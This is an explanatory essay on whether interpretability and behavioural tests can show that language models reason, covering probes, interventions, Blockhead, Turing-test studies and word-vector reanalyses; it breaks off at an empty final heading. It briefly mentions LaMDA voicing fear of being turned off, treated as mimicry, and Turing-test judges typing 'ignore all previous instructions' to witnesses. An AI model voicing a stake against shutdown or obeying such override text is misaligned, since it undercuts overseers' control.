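# Can Looking Inside a Language Model Settle Whether It Thinks? Combining Mechanistic and Behavioural Evidence

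## What is being asked, and what are the two kinds of evidence?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. After developers train it on an enormous body of writing, it can answer questions, write code and hold a conversation. People often say that such programs know things, work things out or understand what they are told, and philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether this is literally true. Much of the argument depends on what the models write. A younger field, mechanistic interpretability, studies the computation a model performs between receiving a question and answering it. Chris Olah coined the field's name in 2020, according to the history in Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024).

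The question "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" takes two steps to answer. Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) gave models such two-step questions and required an immediate answer, with no written working. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of them right, while the older GPT-4 got 9.7%. Suppose a model answers "radon".

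The model may have reasoned, first retrieving the number 86 and then using it to retrieve the element. It may have recalled the whole answer because its training text contained the same question or a similar one. Or it may have used a shortcut, a process that gives right answers in the cases tested without the competence those answers suggest. For example, a model asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands can answer "Paris" simply because the tower and the city are so often mentioned together, without using the fact that the tower is in France. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that models frequently skip the intermediate step, and that in one study performance fell by nearly a factor of three when researchers removed the direct shortcuts.

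Carefully chosen questions can rule out some of these rival explanations. Greenblatt picked question types with so many possible answers that always guessing the most likely one would score under 5%, and combined largely unrelated facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a stricter control, in which researchers trained models on invented facts so that no earlier text could have contained the combined answer. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. The failure is hard to interpret, since facts added by late training seem to behave differently from those learned in the main training. The success is more informative, because neither memory nor a ready-made association can explain it.

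Such controls still rely on evidence from outside the model. Suppose that, as the model answers the Tesla question, researchers find an internal state that stands for 86, change it to stand for 79, and see the answer change to "gold". They would have good grounds for saying that the model took two steps. (Anthropic researchers have done a very similar experiment with a question about Dallas and Austin.) But someone could accept that and still doubt that the model reasoned as a chemistry student does, since a pocket calculator takes steps too. Whether internal evidence can identify the process is therefore a separate question from whether identifying the process would settle that the model thinks.

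"Thought" here covers belief, reasoning, understanding and intention. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, treats belief and intention as propositional attitudes, or stances towards a proposition. A person can believe that it is raining, intend to have lunch soon, or suppose that it is raining to see what would follow. The stance matters as much as the content, because a system that expects a war is very different from one that has a war as its goal. Reasoning moves from some of these attitudes to others because of their content. Understanding is the loosest of the four terms, and roughly means a grasp of a subject that carries over to new cases.

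Whether a system thinks is a separate question from whether it is conscious, meaning whether there is anything it is like to be that system. Chalmers holds that the gap between computation and consciousness is much wider than the gap between computation and belief, so an argument from a system's mechanisms could show that it has beliefs without showing that it is conscious.

### From text to prediction

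A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It may receive "strawberry" as "str", "aw" and "berry", to borrow the example that Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) use in *Deflating Deflationism*. For each token the model looks up a list of numbers in a table. It then passes the lists through a stack of layers, and each layer adjusts them in two ways. An operation known as attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward step transforms what is already at each position. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) puts the whole update in one line:

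hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + fˡ

Here hˡ is the list of numbers at some position after layer l, aˡ is what attention adds, and fˡ is what the feed-forward step adds. Each layer adds to the old list rather than replacing it, and researchers call this running total the residual stream.

The lists are the model's activations. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a model with 32 layers that keeps 4,096 numbers per layer for each token it reads, or about 131,000 numbers per token. Activations change with every input, while the weights, which determine how each layer transforms what it receives, are fixed by training. Chalmers compares this to human belief. Someone asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. A standing belief like this would correspond to something in the weights, while a judgment made in the moment would correspond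 to a pattern of activations.

Only the last position has access to the whole text, so the model computes its prediction there. It turns the final activation at that position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The program then samples a token from those probabilities (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). To continue the text, it adds the token to the end and runs the procedure again.

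In the Tesla case, the model writes nothing between the question and the answer, so any step by way of 86 has to take place in the activations. This fits well with Greenblatt's finding that adding a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60%. The count holds no information about Tesla or radon, so it most likely helps by giving the layers more positions at which to compute.

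Training, not a programmer, produced the procedure that the layers carry out, and it need not resemble the one a person would use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a small model that learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using a Fourier transform, a technique that breaks a signal into waves. Nobody would have guessed this method from the model's correct answers alone.

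Behavioural evidence is what a system outputs in response to given inputs. It includes the step-by-step reasoning that many models now write before answering, and whatever they report about themselves. If a model writes "Tesla died at 86, so the element is radon", that sentence is also output, and it may or may not describe what led to the answer. Chalmers cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which models often gave false reasons for their answers. Internal evidence is what researchers find about the states and processes between input and output.

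### Reading and changing the inside

Researchers get evidence from inside a model by reading its internal states or by changing them. To read them, they usually use a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from another model's activations. To find out whether part of an image network carries information about cats, a researcher records its activations for many pictures, with and without cats, and trains the probe to tell the two sets apart. If the probe does well on new pictures, that part of the network carries the information. The network may still not use it, and Sharkey and colleagues list this among the open problems with probes, because probes detect correlations, which need not be causal.

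Researchers can address that gap by intervening, which means changing an internal state on purpose and observing how the output changes. In the best-known example, which Chalmers describes, Meng and colleagues gave the language model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and got "Paris". They then scrambled the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", and the model stopped producing "Paris". Next they restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. The ones that mattered most were those just before the output, as one would expect, and certain activations in a middle layer. The researchers then altered that layer's weights so that the model placed the tower in Rome. When asked how to visit the tower, the altered model produced advice to travel to Rome.

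A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. Templeton and colleagues searched for features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which re-describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a long list. Their largest list had 34 million features, of which only about 100 were active at a time. One feature responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, and when the researchers amplified it, the model talked obsessively about the bridge. Other bridges could also activate this feature, so labelling it "Golden Gate Bridge" is a little too narrow. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers use "feature" both for the pattern inside the model and for the thing in the world that the pattern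 stands for; here it always means the pattern.

A circuit is a set of connected parts inside a model that together carry out a step or task. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain how a model given the sequence "ABABA" can predict "B" using two kinds of attention head, the units that perform the attention operation. Some heads search for an earlier "A", and others attend to the token that came after it. These two operations will continue any repeating pattern, so the circuit explains an ability and not just one answer. A full explanation would also have to cover how the model recognises that the sequence repeats, and how it gets from attending to "B" to predicting it.

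Mechanistic and behavioural evidence overlap. A researcher who intervenes on GPT-J learns the result by reading what it writes next. Williams and colleagues argue that behaviour is also useful before an intervention, because patterns of error in unusual cases can suggest which mechanism to look for.

### Confirming, defeating and refining

Internal evidence can support a claim about thought. If a model's answer "radon" depends on an internal state that carries the number 86, that is evidence that the model reasoned to the answer rather than recalling it or linking Tesla directly to radon, because neither of those needs such a state.

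Evidence can also defeat a claim, and philosophers distinguish two ways it can do so. A rebutting defeater, in the terms of Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning*, is a reason to think the conclusion is false. For example, someone who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white, and then sees a black one. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference, and it leaves open whether the conclusion is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives the example of a factory visitor who sees widgets that look red, and then learns that red lamps are shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but the visitor has lost the reason for thinking so.

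Evidence from inside a model can supply both kinds of defeater. Suppose a model names Paris as the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, and researchers disable every state they can find that carries "France". If the model still answers "Paris" by the same route, they have a rebutting defeater for the claim that it reasoned by way of France. An undercutting defeater could come from what *Opening the Black Box* calls "shortcut neurons", which link the first item in a chain directly to the last. If that link is strong enough to produce the answer unaided, the right answer no longer supports the claim that the model took the intermediate step, although it may still have done so. Either finding applies only to the question tested, so a shortcut on one question does not show that the model takes shortcuts on all of them.

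Not every description of a model's workings is a defeater. People often object that a language model is "just predicting the next token" or "just multiplying matrices". Grzankowski and colleagues reply that such an explanation undermines a mental one only if the two compete and the non-mental one is better. An account of someone's neurons does not ordinarily compete with an account of that person's reasons, and predicting the word that completes a syllogism is itself a logical task. They add that "matrix multiplication" fits any output, so it doesn't help predict what a model will get right. A specific shortcut does compete with reasoning as an explanation, and researchers can use it to predict which questions the model should fail.

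A defeater can itself be defeated. Models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", which looks like evidence that they cannot count. But a model that receives the word as three tokens does not receive the letters separately, and Grzankowski and colleagues compare its failure to a limit of perception. This fact about the model's inner workings undercuts the behavioural evidence that it cannot count.

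The last use of internal evidence, and perhaps the most common, is to refine a claim. After the edit to GPT-J, the model tended to go from the Eiffel Tower to Rome, but not from Rome to the tower. The prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not produce "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome could normally go in both directions. Saying that the model "believes" the tower is in Rome is therefore too strong, or at least needs a qualification, and this became clear only through the edit.

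In each of these uses the argument from a model's workings to its thoughts has the same shape. For the Tesla question it runs as follows:

1. Behaviour: the model answers two-step questions correctly, including some whose answers it cannot have memorised.
2. Mechanism: it does so by forming a state that carries the intermediate result and using that state to find the answer.
3. Bridge principle: a system that reaches answers by forming and using intermediate results in this way is reasoning.
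4. Conclusion: the model is reasoning.

Experiments bear on the premises about behaviour and mechanism, and the two kinds of evidence support each other. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) recommends behavioural tests for belief partly because they specify exactly what behaviour a mechanism would have to explain. The paper leaves open whether belief requires any particular internal state, which is a question about the bridge principle that no probe or intervention directly settles.

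Chalmers accepts an inference of this form and says the bridge principle would have to come from psychosemantics, a theory of what gives mental states their content. With a complete theory of this kind and complete knowledge of a model's computations and surroundings, we should be able to infer the model's beliefs and goals. Nobody has such a theory, though Chalmers expects that partial ones are within reach. In the meantime, what we can conclude depends heavily on how much the bridge principle requires. Chalmers notes that a thermostat set to 70 degrees has a goal in an undemanding sense. If beliefs and desires require a mind, the thermostat has neither, and the same experiments on a language model would not settle whether the model has them.

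Rebutting defeaters also need a bridge principle, in negative form. To conclude that a model did not reason because it never formed the intermediate result, one must accept that reasoning requires forming that result. Undercutting defeaters only need to show that the behaviour would have been the same whether or not the model reasoned.

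## What can behaviour alone not settle?

If something that does not think could give exactly the same answers as something that does, no set of answers can prove that a system thinks. The philosopher Ned Block tried to describe such a thing in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). His target was a view that grew out of the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to stop asking whether machines can think and ask instead whether one could pass for a human in typed conversation. The test relies on a human judge, who may be gullible or prejudiced, so Block first strengthened the view by defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, as opposed to being cleverer than someone else. Defining it as a capacity avoids some easy counterexamples, such as people who are paralysed or playing dumb, who could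 still reply sensibly if nothing stopped them.

### A table of every conversation

Imagine every conversation that two people could type in an hour. There are finitely many, because there are finitely many things a person can type in that time. A very large team goes through them and records all those in which the second party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A simple machine then uses the recordings. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the next sentence. When the judge answers, the machine narrows its search to conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on until the hour is up. Philosophers call this machine Blockhead, and the argument from it runs as follows:

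1. The machine would reply sensibly to anything a judge could type.
2. The machine is not intelligent, because all it does is look things up.
3. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence.
4. So whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

Block calls the conclusion psychologism. It requires only that at least one way of producing the behaviour does not amount to thinking, so it allows that minds unlike ours can think. Suppose we met Martians who wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, and psychologists then found that their minds worked quite differently from ours. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. Likewise, a language model's being unlike a brain does not by itself count against the view that it thinks.

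McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, traces the idea of the table to a passing remark by John McCarthy in 1956. He also quotes Claude Shannon and McCarthy, who wrote in the same year that a definition of machine thinking must involve how the machine arrives at its responses.

### Could there be such a table?

Some doubts about the machine's performance are easy to meet. Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so, as McDermott notes, the table must store the timing of each reply along with the words. The size of the table is a bigger problem. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and conversations 1,000 tokens long. The number of possible strings is

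50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = (10^4.699)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10^4699

Most of these strings are gibberish, but excluding them still leaves too many to store. Block considers an estimate of 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences, which gives 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations at a hundred sentences an hour. McDermott points out that the index can omit the machine's replies, because the judge's remarks determine them. If the judge types half the tokens, that still leaves about 10^2349 possible entries. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, and a trillion-weight model has only 10^12 weights, so no real language model can be such a table.

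Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence and one possible counterexample refutes a definition. The philosophers Copeland and Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, reply that Turing never offered a definition. On their reading, Turing claimed only that any machine that does well in the actual world thinks, and a table too big for the universe is no objection to that claim.

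This reply does protect behaviour as evidence about real machines, but sensible conversation then counts as evidence partly because we know something about the inside of the machine, namely that no real machine has room for the table. Daniel Dennett proposed building such a condition into the definition of intelligence, which would become the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion in the amount of searching. Block points out that this amendment puts a condition on internal processing, which concedes psychologism.

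The arithmetic shows that a model cannot store every conversation separately, but it does not rule out simple rules that each cover many conversations. A rule that gives one fixed reply whenever a conversation opens with a certain token takes one line to write down and covers 50,000⁹⁹⁹ strings, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁴. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that imitates a psychiatrist, uses rules not much more complex than this. It looks for key words and ranks them. If someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", the word "father" outranks "everybody", and ELIZA asks what else comes to mind about the person's father. If it finds no key word, it may go back to an earlier remark that contained "my". Block puts the whole program at two hundred lines, and reports that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

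ELIZA soon fails when someone sets out to test it. But people in long conversations also get bored, misread things and wander off the subject, and Block suggests that a machine with relatively few stored conversations and a bag of tricks might do as well as most people. A large language model has room for a great deal of stored text and far better tricks than ELIZA's. McDermott objects to moving from the table to the bag of tricks, because the table is certain to pass, having an entry for everything, but nobody has shown that a bag of tricks would. He is right, so the thought experiment cannot tell us whether shortcuts explain any particular model's success. That depends on which shortcuts the model has and what people ask it.

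### Is the table unintelligent?

According to Block, the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and any intelligence it exhibits belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but the grandmasters thought of them.

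A defender of behavioural tests can accept that the table's intelligence lies in its makers and still hold that sensible conversation is a reliable sign of intelligence, with the judge mistaken only about where the intelligence is. Block replies in a footnote that a table produced by cosmic accident would have no makers and would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary. That seems correct as a point about what intelligence is. But accidents on that scale are too unlikely to matter in practice, so a long, sensible conversation does point to intelligence somewhere in the system's history.

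The intelligence in a language model's output could obviously belong to the people who wrote the training text rather than to the model. Block argues that if engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, the resulting intelligence would be the machine's own, much as a child's intelligence is the child's own however hard the parents worked at it. By this standard, a model deserves credit for a pun it puts together from what it has learned about sounds and meanings, but not for repeating a stored pun that someone else wrote, even though the two puns may be identical.

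Other philosophers deny that the table is unintelligent, or at least that we can be sure it is. Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes, held that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker, we could say it knows the language with as much justification as we say this of a human, however different its mechanisms. On this view, a system that would respond well in every possible case has everything that thinking requires.

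McDermott argues that we cannot dismiss the giant table's intelligence without further argument. Suppose that cognitive scientists write a program that models a human mind, and that we are willing to say it thinks. There are automatic ways to make a program faster by replacing calculations with stored results. If a computer applied them thoroughly enough, it could turn the program into the giant table without changing the program's behaviour at any point, and without anyone acting out the conversations to fill the table in. McDermott concludes that we should credit the table with whatever mental states we were willing to credit to the original program.

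One can object that an answer sheet gives a student the same answers as long division without doing any division, although somebody or something had to do the division once to fill in the sheet. But McDermott does weaken the comparison with a toaster, which appeals largely because we think of the small search program and forget the unimaginably large table it searches. More conversation with the machine could not resolve this disagreement, because the two sides already agree about everything the machine would say.

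### Children, crows and a horse

In 2023 Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft gave GPT-4 tasks inspired by psychological research on intelligence, along with problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law, and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. In *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) makes two objections to judging GPT-4 by its outputs.

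The first objection is that a test that works for children or animals may not work for a language model. In a false-belief test, a child has to predict that someone will look for the cookies where that person wrongly thinks they are. When a child passes, we infer that much the same thing is going on in the child as in an adult who passes. We can infer this because evolutionary biology and brain studies give us reason to think that children's brains work in many of the ways adults' brains do. To a lesser extent, we have similar grounds for comparing ourselves with a crow that bends a piece of straw to get food out of a bottle. GPT-4 has no such biological kinship with us, and it was trained on more internet text than any child has read. The objection is an undercutting defeater, meaning that it challenges the inference from GPT-4's test results to its intelligence. GPT-4 could still be intelligent,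 perhaps in an alien way.

Grzankowski's other objection is that intelligent-looking behaviour may be mimicry. Blockhead illustrates this, as does John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written instructions. Grzankowski is open to the idea that language models have some intelligence, but he thinks that research on their inner workings can give better grounds for it than conversation does. Such research includes work on Othello-GPT, a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello.

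Clever Hans, a horse of the early twentieth century, is a famous case of mimicry outside philosophy. He answered sums by tapping a hoof, so when asked for seven times two, he tapped fourteen times. His owner sincerely believed in his abilities, according to Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are*. Investigators questioned Hans with and without a crowd, with and without blinders, and with different people asking. According to Grzankowski, his success depended on whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans was impressively skilled at picking up slight cues that people gave without meaning to, but he wasn't doing arithmetic.

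The investigators discovered that Hans the horse was reading faces rather than multiplying, and they did so without looking inside him. They tested him in a situation where a horse that could multiply would succeed and one that read faces would fail. His case shows that correct answers can mislead, but also that behavioural evidence can distinguish between explanations when investigators vary the conditions carefully.

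### Learning from human text

A language model can mimic people far more thoroughly than Hans could, because it is trained on their writing. If that writing includes a test and its answers, a good score may show only that the model has memorised the answers. Even if the exact test is absent, the training text contains plenty of material on how people in a given state of mind talk.

Andrews and Birch call this the gaming problem in *To know if we've created sentient AI* (also published by York University's news site YFile, 2023). The essay is about sentience, the capacity to feel. It discusses Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient after it produced statements about a deep fear of being turned off. From a person, such statements would be evidence of fear. But LaMDA was trained on many human descriptions of feelings, including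 ones that people find believable, so we should expect it to produce similar descriptions whether or not it feels anything. Gaming in this sense requires no intention to deceive. Andrews and Birch contrast LaMDA with an octopus or crab, which has not learned from human records what humans find convincing. When such an animal shows many different signs of pain, the best explanation is that it is in pain.

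Part of this argument carries over to thought. People often write phrases such as "wait, let me check that" when they are reasoning, so a model might produce them only because people do. Imitation is harder to accept as the explanation for a correct solution to a new problem, because a solution can resemble correct ones and still be wrong. Gaming therefore weakens evidence based on sounding right more than evidence from results that someone can check independently, such as a program that runs. Andrews and Birch recommend looking for signs that a system cannot game, such as the kinds of computation it performs, though they think we cannot yet use theories of consciousness to identify which computations matter.

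### Models that pass the Turing test

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) was the first paper to report that language models had passed a three-party Turing test. Each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine simultaneously on a split screen, and after at most five minutes had to say which was the person. The judges and the people they talked to were 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online, who played 1,023 games. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a replication with fifteen-minute conversations. Some models received a "persona" prompt, an instruction to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the percentage of games in which the judge took the machine for the human.

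| System | Students, 5 min | Online, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Online, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 | – |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 | 17 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 | – |

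A machine that nobody could tell from a person would score about 50%. GPT-4.5 with the persona scored much higher, so judges picked it more often than they picked the human. ELIZA's low scores show that the judges were not simply guessing.

These figures do not measure how well the systems think. Instructions about what sort of person to imitate raised GPT-4.5's result from 36% to 73%, but surely did not double its ability to reason. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, and Jones and Bergen found that some judges chose ELIZA as the human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude. Judges made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. In explaining their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen describes the test as increasingly a measure of humanlikeness.

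Jones and Bergen argue that the models did not win by superficial tricks alone, because to pass, a machine has to seem more human than a real person in at least half its games. But they also say that seeming human means matching what the judge expects of humans and departing from what the judge expects of machines. A system might do that very well while thinking very little, and one that thinks well might fail because it writes too formally. The five-minute games also had a median of only eight messages, which is a tiny sample of the unlimited capacity in Block's definition.

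### Novel problems and altered cases

The judges who did best in these games typed something strange, such as random letters, or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Jones and Bergen are unsure whether these moves helped or better judges happened to use them. Either way, an odd question is most informative when the rival explanations predict different answers to it, as they did when someone who did not know the answer questioned Hans.

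In an old puzzle, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. The usual solution takes seven crossings. If testers change the puzzle so that the boat holds all three, a system that works the problem out should answer that one crossing is enough, while a system that has stored the usual solution may well recite all seven. Testers can also make changes that should not matter, such as replacing the animals or reordering the sentences. If the answer then gets worse, the system was probably relying on the wording.

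Testing a model on new problems also helps control for memorised answers. Bubeck and colleagues asked GPT-4 for unusual combinations of skills and subjects, and Grzankowski accepts that this is at least a partial control. It is only partial because a request that seems original to the tester may resemble something in the training text. Invented facts, like those in the two-hop experiments, are a stronger control.

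The more varied the problems a system solves, the fewer shortcuts could explain its success. Success on varied new problems is therefore good evidence of a general ability, even if nobody looks inside the model. It is weaker evidence of how the system solves them, because testers can rule out only the processes they have thought of, and two general methods may give the same answer to every problem, as the usual method and the Fourier method do for modular addition.

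Failures also need careful interpretation. People often read an altered puzzle too quickly and give the familiar answer, and we do not conclude that they cannot think. A model that sends the farmer across the river seven times has failed to use the new information about the boat on that occasion. To learn whether it cannot use such information or merely overlooked it, testers would have to point out the change and ask again.

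## Does reading information out of a model show that the model represents it?

Suppose researchers want to use a probe to find out whether a language model's activations carry information about where places are. They collect thousands of place names with known coordinates, run each name through the model, and save the activation at the last token of the name. A linear probe then predicts the latitude, ŷ, by multiplying each number in the activation by a weight and adding up the results:

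ŷ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Training finds the weights that make the squared errors small. A probe with thousands of weights can partly memorise the names it trains on, so researchers usually penalise large weights, and they score the probe only on names left out of training.

For a quantity such as latitude or a year, the usual score is R²:

R² = 1 − (the probe's squared errors) / (the squared errors from always predicting the average)

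Suppose three people died in 1700, 1800 and 1900, and the probe predicts 1750, 1800 and 1850. Its squared errors add up to 5,000. Always predicting the average, 1800, would give 20,000, so R² is 1 − 5,000/20,000, or 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does worse than that baseline scores below 0.

For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a sentence describes pain, researchers often take the average activation for sentences with the property and subtract the average for control sentences without it. The difference is a direction in the activations, and a new sentence's score is how far its activation lies along that direction. The AUC is the probability that a random pain sentence scores higher than a random control sentence. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

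### Places and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, asked whether language models learn only superficial statistics or something more like a picture of the real world. They used linear probes on Meta's Llama-2 models to predict the coordinates of 39,585 places and the years in which 37,539 historical figures died. On names not used to train the probes, R² was 0.88 to 0.91 for the places and 0.79 to 0.84 for the years, depending on the size of the model. Non-linear probes did hardly any better. The predicted coordinates formed a recognisable map of the world when plotted, and Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that such models have "basic ingredients of a world model". Researchers still draw similar conclusions from decoding. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) cites its recovery of dates as support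 for the view that language models form models of time.

Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged that the map might come from the probe rather than from Llama-2. If the activations encoded only which country a place is in, the probe could learn the average latitude of each country and put every town in the middle of its country. To test this, they removed whole countries from the probe's training data. For the largest model, the error on a country rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the probe had seen no places there, on a scale where random guessing gives 0.5. The probe tended to place the missing countries correctly relative to the rest of the world, but not in the right absolute positions. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself has learned something about geography beyond which country each place is in.

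### Could the probe have learned the task itself?

More generally, the worry is that a probe with enough capacity and enough examples can learn almost anything. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this problem. They were probing ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, with 45 possible tags. In their control task, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so that "cat" might always have tag 7 and "run" always tag 31. A probe can succeed at this task only by memorising each word's tag, since the tags have nothing to do with grammar. They subtracted the probe's accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real one and called the difference selectivity.

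A linear probe got 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with an extra layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes do about equally well on the real task, but the second memorises so well that its score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal probe for that task would only memorise. This is a fair criticism of selectivity as a measure of how easily a probe could learn grammar, though the control task still measures how much the probe can memorise.

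Another possible explanation, which control tasks do not address, is that the information is in the activations only because it was already in the words.

### What word vectors already contain

Word vectors, or static embeddings, are older and much simpler than large language models. Each word gets one fixed list of numbers, based on which other words tend to appear near it in a large body of text, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit". In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) reran several well-known probing studies with word vectors in place of the language model's activations. The average of the word vectors in a name, sentence or story stood in for the whole text, and no network processed it.

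Besides places and dates, Barenholtz tested two claims about states more like feelings. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found a direction in 25 language models that separates sentences about painful situations from sentences about other things, such as fear, anger and harmless bodily sensations. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories that never name the emotion a character feels. The Anthropic stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions, written by another model under the same instructions.

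| What the probe predicts | Score | Word vectors | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places | R² | 0.50–0.59 | 0.88–0.91 |
| Year of death | R² | 0.42–0.57 | 0.79–0.84 |
| Pain or control sentence | AUC | 0.85–0.88 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Emotion in a story | AUC | 0.84–0.88 | – |

Word vectors can do this because the words that usually appear near a word carry information about what it refers to. Barenholtz found that the names of eastern places have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while western places are closer to "ucla" and "purdue". None of these words specifies a longitude. Likewise, a story about desperation may describe a man who has lost his job and his wife and faces arrest. Banning the word "desperate" doesn't remove the other words that usually surround it. Even directions that Barenholtz built from the vectors of the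 emotion words, without using any stories, reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80.

Llama-2 still does much better on places and dates, but most of its advantage comes from sorting them into broad groups. A predictor that gives every place the average coordinates of its country gets an R² of 0.96 or more. Llama-2's predictions are weaker within countries, where the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for the smallest Llama-2 model and 0.06 for GloVe, one of the sets of word vectors. None of the systems could put people from the same century in order with any accuracy.

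Part of the remaining gap comes from knowing which place or person a name refers to. Averaging the vectors for the words in a name gives the same result for everyone who shares it. Barenholtz therefore also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which are computed from the words around links to each article and from the articles it is linked with. On the items that have such a vector, these got an R² of 0.79 on coordinates, against about 0.9 for Llama-2, and 0.80 on year of death, against 0.82. Llama-2's typical error in placing a location was 758 km, compared with 2,448 km for the article vectors, so it is still more precise. The comparison also favours the article vectors, because each is already matched to the right place or person, whereas Llama-2 has to identify them from the name, and because the article vectors were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the place names.

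Holding out whole regions is a harder test. When Barenholtz removed an entire continent from the probe's training data, predictions for that continent were worse than giving the average, whichever vectors or activations the probe used. Removing whole periods of history gave an R² of 0.19 for Llama-2 and below zero for the word vectors.

Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack a model of the world. The largest model in these tests had 7 billion weights, and bigger ones may do better. The comparison cannot fully determine whether the advantage over word vectors comes from richer word associations or from something different in kind. It also leaves out what researchers learn by intervening on a model or studying its behaviour.

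The reanalysis therefore undercuts the evidence that Llama-2 represents the world, without showing that the claim is false. Nor does it count against the claim that the information comes from word associations. A detective could infer from the spelling in a letter that its writer grew up in England, and that would still be a perfectly good belief about the writer.

Tagliabue and colleagues have replied to the challenge for pain. They confirmed that word vectors separate pain sentences from controls, but found that word vectors do not reproduce other properties of their pain direction. They gave the language models short conversations in which a user either mistreated the model or described their own suffering. Mistreatment scored 1.03 standard deviations higher than user suffering on the pain direction, while the difference for word vectors ranged from −0.44 to 0.30. When the researchers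 changed insults such as "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot", the score's rise above neutral conversations shrank by about half. This is good evidence that the activations carry information about whom an insult targets, which an average of word vectors mostly lacks, but it does not by itself show that the model represents that information.

### From information to representation

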